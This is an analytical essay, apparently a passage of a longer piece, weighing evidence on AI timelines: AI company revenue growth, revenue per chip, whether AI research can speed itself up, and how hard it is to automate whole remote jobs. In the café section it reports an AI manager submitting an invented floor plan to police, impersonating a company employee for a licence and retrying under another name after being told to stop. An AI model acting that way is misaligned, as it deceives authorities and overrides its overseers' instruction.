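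These figures show clearer signs of a slowdown than NVIDIA's. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. In July, Wiblin calculated for 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's revenue was growing 85-fold a year, a rate that would have taken it past world output in early 2028, though he didn't expect that to happen. Growth of 47% a quarter is 4.6-fold a year, which is still very fast but far below the rate he calculated in July.

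Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $200 billion by the end of the year. If OpenAI finishes at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to finish at $150 billion, more than twice its third-quarter average. In August the AI Futures Project, which uses revenue as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, had expected Anthropic's growth to slow from ten times a year to between five and seven times. Growth in the third quarter was slightly below that range.

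Growth figures from a single quarter can be misleading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. The company warns investors that its rate of growth "may not be sustainable", but such warnings are standard in prospectuses.

Even after slowing, AI company revenue is growing much faster than steady yearly doubling. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated revenue from about $20 billion, multiplying it by 4.1 each year. On that path, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to world output, around the end of 2031, and Erdil's $20 trillion a little over a year earlier. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone was ahead of this path.

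### Revenue per chip

Erdil gave a second reason to doubt that revenue would speed up. In early 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of a few million NVIDIA H100s, and AI companies were earning perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. He calculated that each H100's worth of computing power brought in about $10,000 a year, roughly the world's economic output per person. This figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, although AI had become far more capable, so all of the industry's growth had come from adding chips. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise in revenue per chip before AI had automated much of the economy, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it fell.

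He was right for the rest of 2025, at least about Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of that year, with a 90% range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. Subtracting the first nine months leaves about $2 billion for the last quarter, or $8 billion annualised. That is about $7,000 per H100 equivalent, and under $10,000 even at the low end of Epoch's range.

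Anthropic's revenue per H100 equivalent rose sharply in 2026, though the size of the rise depends on how many chips it added. If its computing power has grown fourfold a year, as Epoch estimates OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents by the end of September and was earning about $20,000 from each. It would have needed almost 7 million to bring that figure back down to $10,000.

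Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion and don't require a guess about chips. Its spending on computing and infrastructure was $14.4 billion higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, a rise of 329%. The accounts imply that it earned about 58 cents for every dollar of computing in 2025 and about $1.77 in 2026, three times as much.

OpenAI's revenue per chip has probably not risen. If its computing power kept growing fourfold a year, the company had nearly 5 million H100 equivalents by the end of September and was earning about $8,000 a year from each. The two companies' combined revenue grew 5.6-fold in a year. The world's computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Dividing the revenue growth by the capacity growth suggests that revenue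 per chip rose by about 70%.

Wiblin noted in July that the cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, even though old chips normally get cheaper. He thinks AI's usefulness is growing faster than the supply of chips.

This counts against Erdil, who expected revenue to grow about as fast as the supply of chips until very late in the process. If revenue per chip also rises every year, total revenue can keep growing quickly even while growth in the chip supply slows. It counts only moderately because some of the rise in revenue per chip may come from a shortage that new factories will relieve, and so far the rise is large at only one company.

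### Is revenue the right thing to measure?

NVIDIA's revenue comes from other companies' investment. A cloud company that buys chips in 2026 is betting on what customers will pay in 2028. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending at perhaps $600 billion in 2026 and estimates that the new data centres will have to bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return, because the chips wear out or become outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than a fifth of that. NVIDIA also supports some of its own demand by guaranteeing up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, most of it for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. If investors lost confidence, NVIDIA's revenue could fall sharply without AI getting any worse.

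NVIDIA's revenue growth could also understate the growth of AI as a whole, because Google, Amazon and others design their own AI chips and could take customers from NVIDIA.

The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful. Erdil compares NVIDIA's revenue with the pay of all remote workers, but an employer who replaces a worker pays an AI company, which pays a cloud company, which pays NVIDIA for chips. NVIDIA would receive only part of the money. Competition between AI companies would also probably push the price of automated work well below the wages it replaces. For both reasons, AI could be doing all remote work while NVIDIA earned far less than $20 trillion. On Erdil's preferred path, the last doubling is the slowest, so lowering the threshold to $10 trillion cuts the wait from 26 years to about 17.5. If growth didn't slow, the same change would shorten the wait by only a year.

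Capability could also arrive before the revenue, though the delay might be shorter than it was for earlier technologies. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If capability does come first, revenue would be a late warning for someone worried about what a very capable AI could do to the world.

AI still has a long way to go by these measures. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $108 billion a year, about 0.5% of Erdil's $20 trillion. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had spent at least $100,000 over a year, up from about 950, but that is a small share of the world's organisations. About 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

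Profits are further behind. In the third quarter, OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Erdil can take all this as evidence that AI can't yet do most of the work. His opponents can answer that an industry growing more than fivefold a year would go from half a percent to 100% in just over three years if nothing slowed it.

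### The numbers to watch in 2027 and 2028

NVIDIA's revenue took almost exactly a year to double up to October 2026, and has to double about 5.4 more times to reach $20 trillion. If each doubling from now on is slower than the last, the paths look like this:

| Growth lost with each doubling | Quarter to October 2027 | Quarter to October 2028 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
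| None | $232 billion (up 100%) | $463 billion (up 100%) | spring 2032 |
| 10% | $216 billion (up 87%) | $381 billion (up 77%) | mid-2034 |
| 20% | $202 billion (up 74%) | $323 billion (up 60%) | autumn 2038 |
| 30% | $188 billion (up 62%) | $281 billion (up 49%) | start of 2047 |

For revenue to reach the threshold by the end of 2035, growth can fall by no more than about 14% with each doubling. Growth above 80% in 2027 and above 70% in 2028 would suggest that it is slowing this gradually, while growth nearer 60% and then 50% would support Erdil's view. NVIDIA's own forecast of 75% is in between, close to the path where growth falls by 20% with each doubling.

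NVIDIA's 2027 result alone won't show whether its revenue is following Erdil's preferred path or a straight line steeper than the one he drew. If its quarterly revenue kept rising by almost $20 billion each quarter, as it did between July and October 2026, it would reach about $194 billion by October 2027 and $273 billion a year later. That line would be four times as steep as Erdil's. It would be hard to distinguish from his preferred path for two years, then fall well behind it.

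The answer should be clearer sooner from OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, which is growing faster, so projections with and without a slowdown diverge more quickly. If the two companies' combined growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling of revenue, they will be earning about $310 billion a year by the third quarter of 2027 and about $620 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028. With no slowdown, those figures would be about $600 billion and $3.4 trillion. Erdil said he would change his mind if OpenAI earned $500 billion, and combined revenue near $3.4 trillion would put at least one of the two companies far above that.

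## Can AI research speed itself up without more computing power?

Even if revenue trends continue without slowing, they suggest that remote work won't be automated until the early 2030s. Forecasters who expect this within two or three years have to assume that AI progress will accelerate, and most of them rely on a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI becomes good enough to do AI research while it is still poor at many other jobs. It improves AI software, the better software supplies more and smarter AI researchers, and they improve the software again. The number of chips stays roughly the same, so progress doesn't have to wait for new factories and power stations.

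Erdil doubts that this speed-up will happen, but he thinks the usual arguments that remote work will be automated in much less than ten years depend on it. Besiroglu similarly told Patel that if AGI did arrive in 2027, it would probably involve a software-only singularity, because there wouldn't be enough chips by then to explain it any other way.

### How the loop would work

Patel put the case for the loop to both men in their interview. He argued that much of AI research is unglamorous work, such as writing faster low-level code or building better training exercises, which thousands of automated researchers could do in parallel. Some of what they found would make AI cheaper to run. Besiroglu guessed that GPT-4o, a later version of OpenAI's GPT-4, cost about a hundredth as much to run as the original for the same ability. A company that managed this again could run a hundred times as many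 automated researchers on the same chips. Patel argued that training would get cheaper too, so the researchers could run more experiments.

Besiroglu thought the logic was sound but incomplete, because the loop accelerates only if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. He had studied how much progress extra research brings in several kinds of software, and the estimates were compatible with either acceleration or steady exponential growth, even on the generous assumption that research requires only thinking.

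With hardware fixed, the loop accelerates if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last. The doublings take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and however many there are, the total never passes 40 months:

12 months ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and the total time grows without limit.

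| Doublings | Research speed | Time needed if the ratio is 0.7 | Time needed if the ratio is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 26 months | 44 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 33 months | 7.4 years |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 39 months | 26 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 40 months | 187 years |

No real company will make its research a million times faster. With a ratio of 0.7, it would hit some other limit first, within about three years.

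Progress could still be very fast for a while with a ratio above 1. If the first doubling took two months instead of a year, all the times in the table would be a sixth as long, and research would be 32 times as fast after 15 months even with a ratio of 1.2. For someone worried about the next ten years, the length of the first doubling may matter as much as the ratio.

The AI Futures Project estimated the ratio at about 0.7 in the model behind *AI 2027*. In its December 2025 model the median was about 1.2, so in the typical simulation the loop would slow down if nothing else contributed. But the ratio was below 1 in 38% of simulations, and below 0.7 in 17%.

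These figures describe what happens after AI has taken over all AI research, and they count only improvements in research taste. Better coding and extra chips would both speed progress further. The group calculated the ratio from three estimates: how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a middling one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 came from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The group had no good measurements of taste, so it looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills.

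By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves. The group also corrected an omission that had made the feedback loop look too fast. It had not accounted for a company's need to train a new model before benefiting from better training methods.

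### Erdil's objections

Erdil estimates about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade to spring 2035, algorithmic progress will run ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. This isn't comparable with the 38%, which assumes that AI has already taken over AI research, whereas Erdil's 10% allows for the chance that this doesn't happen in time.

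He admits that his arguments against the loop are "not very strong", and thinks a software-only singularity has about a 50% chance if they fail. His numbers imply only about a 20% chance that the arguments fail, which seems low given how he describes them. Someone who gave them an even chance of failing would put the probability of a software-only singularity at 25%.

He argues that a researcher's job is too messy to be much easier to automate than other remote work. If he is right, AI will be able to do most other remote jobs by the time the loop starts, so the loop can't bring their automation forward by much. Greenblatt's tests in early 2026 fit this argument, since the AI did far better at ordinary programming than at research.

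However, research could speed up a lot before AI can do all of it. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks that all need doing. As AI takes over some of them, the human researchers move to the rest. With his settings, research would be about 6 times as fast if AI could do half of the tasks in unlimited quantities, and about 370 times as fast if it could do 90% of them. These are upper limits, since no company has unlimited AI labour, but they suggest that Erdil's argument holds only if AI stays bad at a large part of research for a long time.

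### Can thinking replace experiments?

Erdil's main objection is that research also needs computing power and data. Besiroglu offered Patel some circumstantial evidence. Ordinary software has become roughly 30% more efficient each year, about the same rate of improvement as hardware. AI software improved at the same rate until the deep learning era, then improved faster just as developers began to use much more computing power. Advances also tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and several of the biggest, including the transformer design behind today's language models, made better use of chips.

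Patel replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less computing power. Erdil answered that either input can be the bottleneck, so a badly run laboratory can waste its chips. He's right, but his point also means that comparing laboratories won't show how far extra thinking could go with a fixed number of chips.

Patel then cited a survey by Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said they would make about a third as much progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. Automated researchers that think 30 times as fast as people, but share the same chips, would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. If each hour still produced a third as much, they would make ten times as much progress, enough for Erdil's tenfold acceleration. Erdil didn't trust the survey answers, because a researcher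 who is short of chips can still borrow ideas from colleagues who have plenty, and nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry is short of them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this question by looking at what companies buy. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If computing can easily replace people, companies should have bought far more of it per employee in response. The elasticity of substitution measures the strength of this response. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough AI labour can make up for a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the number of chips eventually limits the speed of research.

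Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58, well above 1. But researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu replaced each company's raw computing power with the number of these large experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. On this view, Patel was also wrong to expect help from experiments that need less computing power. Better software reduces the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-4, but the company uses that saving to build a better top model, so an experiment near the new model's level takes as many chips as before.

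The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of each company's training computing. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The assumption now looks doubtful for at least OpenAI, since Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90% of the company's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

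Greenblatt instead replies that Erdil leaves out AI that is much faster and smarter than any person. If nobody were cleverer than today's average person and every brain ran 50 times slower, technology would presumably advance far more slowly. Greenblatt thinks the reverse should also hold, so AI far cleverer than the best scientists and thinking 50 times as fast would speed up many fields enormously. Cleverer researchers might also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

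This is persuasive about slower brains, but it doesn't prove the point about faster ones. The gains from speed could run out, just as a kitchen with one cook and ten ovens gains a lot from a second cook and nothing from a fiftieth. For Erdil to be right, the gains must run out before research is ten times as fast, and no one has shown where that limit is.

### Improvements that need large models

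Forecasters usually assume that better software reduces the computing power AI needs at every scale. Erdil has worked on several estimates of this kind, but he distrusts them. He thinks most important advances take large experiments to discover and work only in large models. On this view, if companies stopped adding chips, there would be no reason to expect software to keep improving at the same pace.

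Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose an AI's ability is its computing power multiplied by its software quality, but software quality above the level of the computing power has no effect. With 100 units of computing power, software of quality 50 gives an ability of 5,000, and software of quality 100 gives 10,000. Software of quality 1,000 still gives only 10,000, so even a brilliant AI researcher could not raise the ability further until the company bought more chips.

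The real world seems to be somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others in which training methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models and 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. This is decent evidence for Erdil's view, although small models did improve. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build large models. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for other methods.

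### What people measured in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough research work for people to measure how much it helped. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the figures below, and Greenblatt's estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's August update.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times |
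| Greenblatt | Speed-up of all labour in AI research (a private estimate) | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic | Its researchers' own estimates of their productivity gain | about 4 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | up about 8 times |
| Anthropic | How often its AI made better research decisions than people | 64%, up from 50% for its 2025 models |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running AI for coding | up 100 times in six months |

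The companies' figures are the most striking and the hardest to check. They also measure how much AI helps with research, while the feedback loop depends on how much that help increases each time AI improves.

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors calculated how fast the help would have to grow. They measure AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and find that progress sustains itself, with no growth in chips or staff, if the product of three numbers is more than 1:

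- The growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- The proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point. Nobody has measured this.
- The number of points AI gains when its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5.

The unknown number therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point has to make research about 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI made the company's researchers four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, the gain was about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the researchers would have become about nine times as productive. The paper concludes that the loop was not yet sustaining itself,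 though it seemed to be getting stronger.

The AI Futures forecasters' assumptions about coding lead to a similar answer. If AI gains 15 points a year and engineers' extra speed from AI doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, engineers' productivity now rises by about 6% for each point and will rise by about 11% for each point when the Automated Coder arrives. Even if the extra speed doubles every three and a half months, the increase per point only reaches 15% at about that time. The forecasters' predictions of very rapid progress therefore depend on AI taking over the rest of research, including choosing experiments.

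A different assumption about software efficiency could reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and a gain of 9% would mean that the loop was already sustaining itself. However, research effort has probably been growing faster since AI began to do so much of the work, which would raise the threshold.

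Tadepalli, of the AI governance organisation GovAI, found the same weak point in October 2026. Older models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. Each must improve quickly enough to score above 1. The score for tasks was 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the score for work per chip was 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

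The loop took off in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It never took off in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in software efficiency, but did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth. His model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so the 49% is the chance of a take-off if Erdil is wrong about those shortages. Erdil's own estimate for that case is very close to 49%.

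METR's November finding, that AI was helping Anthropic to improve its models about twice as fast as before, is newer than either paper. If it is right, Erdil was too sceptical in 2025, when he told Patel that the data didn't support claims of a large acceleration. Even then, the loop may not be sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, and can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration. Suppose each improvement leads, through AI's help, to half of another one. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which comes to 2. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

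In Burtsev's model, the threshold is the point at which each improvement leads to one further improvement. Even above it, the time a company needs to build each new AI model limits the pace. If every improvement leads to 1.5 more but they take six months to reach the next AI model, the extra gains can grow by at most half every six months, however many AI researchers the company has. METR looked inside only one company, but companies also learn from one another, so the whole industry could cross the threshold before any single company does.

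Even a self-sustaining loop might not automate most remote jobs for some time. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is most likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient without getting much better at messy work, unless it also discovered a way to learn new jobs quickly.

### An experiment that AI companies could run

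Besiroglu told Patel that some companies have several teams training models, each with different numbers of people and chips, and he wished they would publish how the teams compare. But he doubted that even this would be much help, because AI that automated research would give a company vastly more labour with the same chips. Companies rarely let their inputs get so far out of proportion, since it is wasteful.

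Cheap AI labour makes the experiment more practical. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, using AI instead of people. A company could give some teams 30 times as much AI labour as others, but the same chips for experiments, and measure how much each team reduced the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. Repeating this with small and large models would show whether the improvements depend on model size. The experiment would also provide some of the data on software efficiency that Tadepalli considers most valuable.

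If the teams with 30 times the labour made ten times the progress, as the answers to Kokotajlo's survey imply they would, Erdil's main objection would fail. If they made only twice the progress, and each further 30-fold increase in labour doubled it again, a tenfold acceleration on the same chips would take about 80,000 times as much AI labour.

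## How hard and how costly is it to automate whole remote jobs?

Faster AI research would speed up the automation of remote work only if it led to AI that can do whole jobs at a price employers will pay. Erdil doubts that this will happen soon. He thinks a job is much harder to automate than its separate tasks, and that AI able to do every remote job would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support the first claim, though they don't show how much longer whole jobs will take to automate. The second claim looks like a weaker reason to expect a delay, because at recent rates of growth the world would have the computing power he thinks is needed by the early 2030s.

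### From tasks to projects

AI does best on exam-like tests. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, consists of well-defined assignments that experienced professionals wrote for 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models at first beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. People graded the original answers and AI graded the later ones, so AI's real lead may be smaller.

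Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI's work on about 6,000 tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. The raters had experience in the relevant jobs. AI succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and at more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, it will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. These results don't show that AI could take over office work entirely, because "success" means work of minimally sufficient quality and the study covers only text tasks that a language model could attempt.

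Scores are much lower when AI has to finish something large. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI systems complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, and asked people whether a client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is probably out of date, because it came just before the coding agents that impressed so many programmers. But AI fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, when it launched in June 2026. AA-Briefcase, a test from about the same time, sets a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files to sort through. Claude Fable 5, the best model on it, fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

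All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the difference. Suppose a project has 20 parts, the client rejects it if any part is wrong, and mistakes in different parts are unrelated:

| Success on each part | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | less than 0.1% |
| 88% | 8% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

Mertens and colleagues' projections for 2030 range from AI that nearly always fails at such a project to AI that usually succeeds. AI can therefore get steadily better at almost everything for years while hardly any jobs disappear. Today's low scores on whole projects are also poor evidence that automation is far away, because they could rise very quickly once AI seldom fails at the parts.

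Mistakes aren't independent in practice, though. An AI that notices its own errors can correct them and do better than the table suggests, but some failures persist however often it tries. According to a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin reports for 80,000 Hours, when a model completes a group of tasks half the time on average, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. An employer with even a few tasks that the model never completes still needs staff to do them.

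Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. The Epoch AI researcher who tried AI on three pieces of their own work in February 2026 expected it to be capable of all three by about early 2029, but expected to keep the job for several years after that. If AI learned to prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, staff would put more effort into follow-up questions during recording. The researcher thought such shifts could go on "surprisingly far", partly because people often don't notice an obstacle until they run into it.

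If AI gains one large competence every few years, as Besiroglu suggests, we should expect sudden jumps in what it can do. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of such jumps and describe progress as a rising tide, in which AI improves at many tasks at once. This is only mild evidence against measuring progress by counting competences, because all the tasks they studied were of a kind that language models can attempt, so the study couldn't have detected an ability that the models lack altogether.

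### An AI in charge of a café

In the most realistic tests, AI runs a small business. Andon Labs put AI in full charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and 80,000 Hours describes how they were doing in July 2026.

The café's AI manager, Mona, supervises two baristas through Slack. It found electricity and broadband suppliers and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, with an invented floor plan. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence and, after the company told it to stop, tried again under another employee's name. It orders supplies irregularly and sometimes misses the deadline, which leaves the café without food or coffee. When fresh tomatoes went off, it used canned tomatoes in the sandwiches instead. In two months the café sold about $10,000 of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

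The San Francisco shop lost money, going from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Its AI manager is decent at day-to-day operations but does almost no long-term strategic planning.

Wiblin is right that this is partly a success. Two AI systems are running real premises with staff and customers, and most new cafés run by people go out of business too. But a new human manager would stop making many of Mona's mistakes after a few weeks, and an owner who had to watch for them would save little work.

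Other experiments show similarly mixed results. Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine business. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Some newer models do worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, and the winning tactics are ruthless. In the AI Village, groups of models take on real-world projects. They have raised $2,000 for charity and attracted 23 people to an event in a park. Wiblin concludes that models still fail at messy work, but much less badly than before.

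### How far behind is messy work?

Everyone in this debate agrees that AI is worse at messy work than at clean, checkable work. A forecast depends on how many years AI's performance on messy work lags behind, and whether that gap is shrinking.

Epoch AI reports that AI's time horizons are roughly 40 to 100 times shorter for one kind of messy work, operating a computer by looking at the screen, than for programming. But they double about twice a year, much as the horizons for programming did. The gap is five to seven doublings, which suggests that AI that works through a screen is about three years behind AI that writes code. If all remote work lagged by three years, it would make little difference to a date like 2045. Erdil's argument requires a much longer lag for other kinds of work, or one that grows.

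Nobody knows whether the lag between AI succeeding at clean projects and at messy ones grows. Wiblin considers this one of the most important research questions in AI forecasting, and says no existing test can answer it, because it isn't clear what it would mean for AI to improve "20%" at running a café. Researchers could instead measure the lag in years. They would give new AI systems the same clean and messy projects every six months, and record how long after succeeding at a clean project AI succeeds at a messy one that takes people equally long. If the lag stayed near three years through 2028, whole jobs should be automated fairly soon after programming. If it kept getting longer, Erdil's late date would look much more reasonable. Wiblin would also change his mind considerably if the AI-run shops became profitable in competition with human managers.

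### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In April 2025, Erdil told Patel that AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of that year. He didn't say how reliably, which makes the prediction hard to score. In February 2026, the Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents a similarly fiddly task, copying an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and to Epoch's own site. Anthropic's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. A few months later, Mona was arranging a broadband contract. Erdil was probably right to within a few months, provided that the traveller checks the booking for mistakes. He was also right that this ability alone would not automate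 a job.

Besiroglu's test was whether AI could finish a newly released computer game that it had never seen. AI agents became much better at *Pokémon* over the year to February 2026, but *Pokémon* isn't a new game. Vending-Bench 2 is closer to what he meant. Models struggle with it because they don't step back to work out how to maximise profit, as any sensible human player would. But it simulates only one business, and his test requires an arbitrary game. A fair trial would use ten or twenty games released after the model's training ended, with no hints and no software built for any particular game. If an AI finished most of them about as fast as an ordinary player, Besiroglu would have to shorten his timeline substantially.

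Erdil also said, in a remark that has held up less well, that he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting to mathematicians, or notice a useful resemblance between two fields, despite knowing so much about both. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to 80,000 Hours, the proof used a technique from a very different branch of mathematics. AI thus made this kind of connection about a year after Erdil remarked on its absence, although it did so in mathematics, where his theory says AI should do well.

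### Moravec's paradox and the price of AI work

That theory is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Evolution has had far longer to improve sight and movement than advanced language, which Besiroglu told Patel is perhaps only 100,000 years old. Human brains are therefore extremely good at the older skills but rather poor at newer ones, so a machine can beat us at the newer skills without being very good in absolute terms.

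A test that predicts how well people will do a job can be a poor predictor for AI. People who win programming competitions are usually good engineers too. But in early 2025, the AI model that seemed best at competition problems was not the one that helped programmers most.

Patel objected that long-term planning is recent too, since no animal can do remote work. By Besiroglu's own logic, then, AI should quickly learn to plan. Erdil answered that animals can also pursue long-term goals. Patel thought evolution had instilled those goals, as in a lion that stalks a gazelle, but Erdil replied that the genome doesn't hold much information. He thought people do better than animals mainly because language and imitation give them far better material to learn from. If he's right, acting over long periods is an old skill and therefore hard to automate. AI's rapid progress on long programming projects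 in 2026 favours Patel's view, while its poor performance as a café manager supports Erdil.

Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the work of OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks closer to what evolution shaped people to do. He concludes that by the time AI can do the hardest parts of remote work, it may be no faster or cheaper than a person.

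The best evidence against this is the Redwood Research analysis, which found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at about 3% of a person's as the tasks got longer. On Erdil's view, one might have expected that share to rise. However, METR's tasks are nearly all clean technical work, so they got longer without getting much closer to the kind of work evolution prepared us for. Testing his claim properly would require cost data from messy jobs that AI has completed to a professional standard, and it hasn't completed many of those.

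Even if the first AI able to do a job cost more than the employee, the price might soon fall. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, an AI that cost ten times as much as a person would cost the same after about a year. But these price falls were measured using test scores and may not apply to long, messy projects. Epoch AI also warns that a shortage of computing power is likely if current trends continue, especially for the long-running work that AI agents do, and would raise the price of using the best models.

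### As much computing power as every human brain

The last part of Erdil's case is an estimate of when there will be enough chips. It has four steps:

- If the performance of AI chips per dollar keeps improving at its present pace, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 2045. (An operation here is one 16-bit calculation, such as a multiplication.)
- If the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing, it will get 3 × 10³³ operations a year.
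- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so that is roughly 10²⁶ operations a second.
- If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴.

On these figures, AI in 2045 would have about twelve times the computing power of all human brains, which Erdil rounds to "around ten times". He calls 2045 a good default date for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance. By his reasoning, AI should be able to do this years earlier, when its computing power equals that of all human brains. He allows the extra factor of ten because $10 trillion is an enormous amount to spend and because AI may use its computing power less efficiently than a brain does.

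At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. Reaching 8 × 10²⁴ requires eleven doublings. Erdil didn't calculate how long that would take at the current pace. According to Epoch AI, the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, eleven doublings would take about six and a half years, until mid-2031, so Erdil's later date depends on growth slowing a lot.

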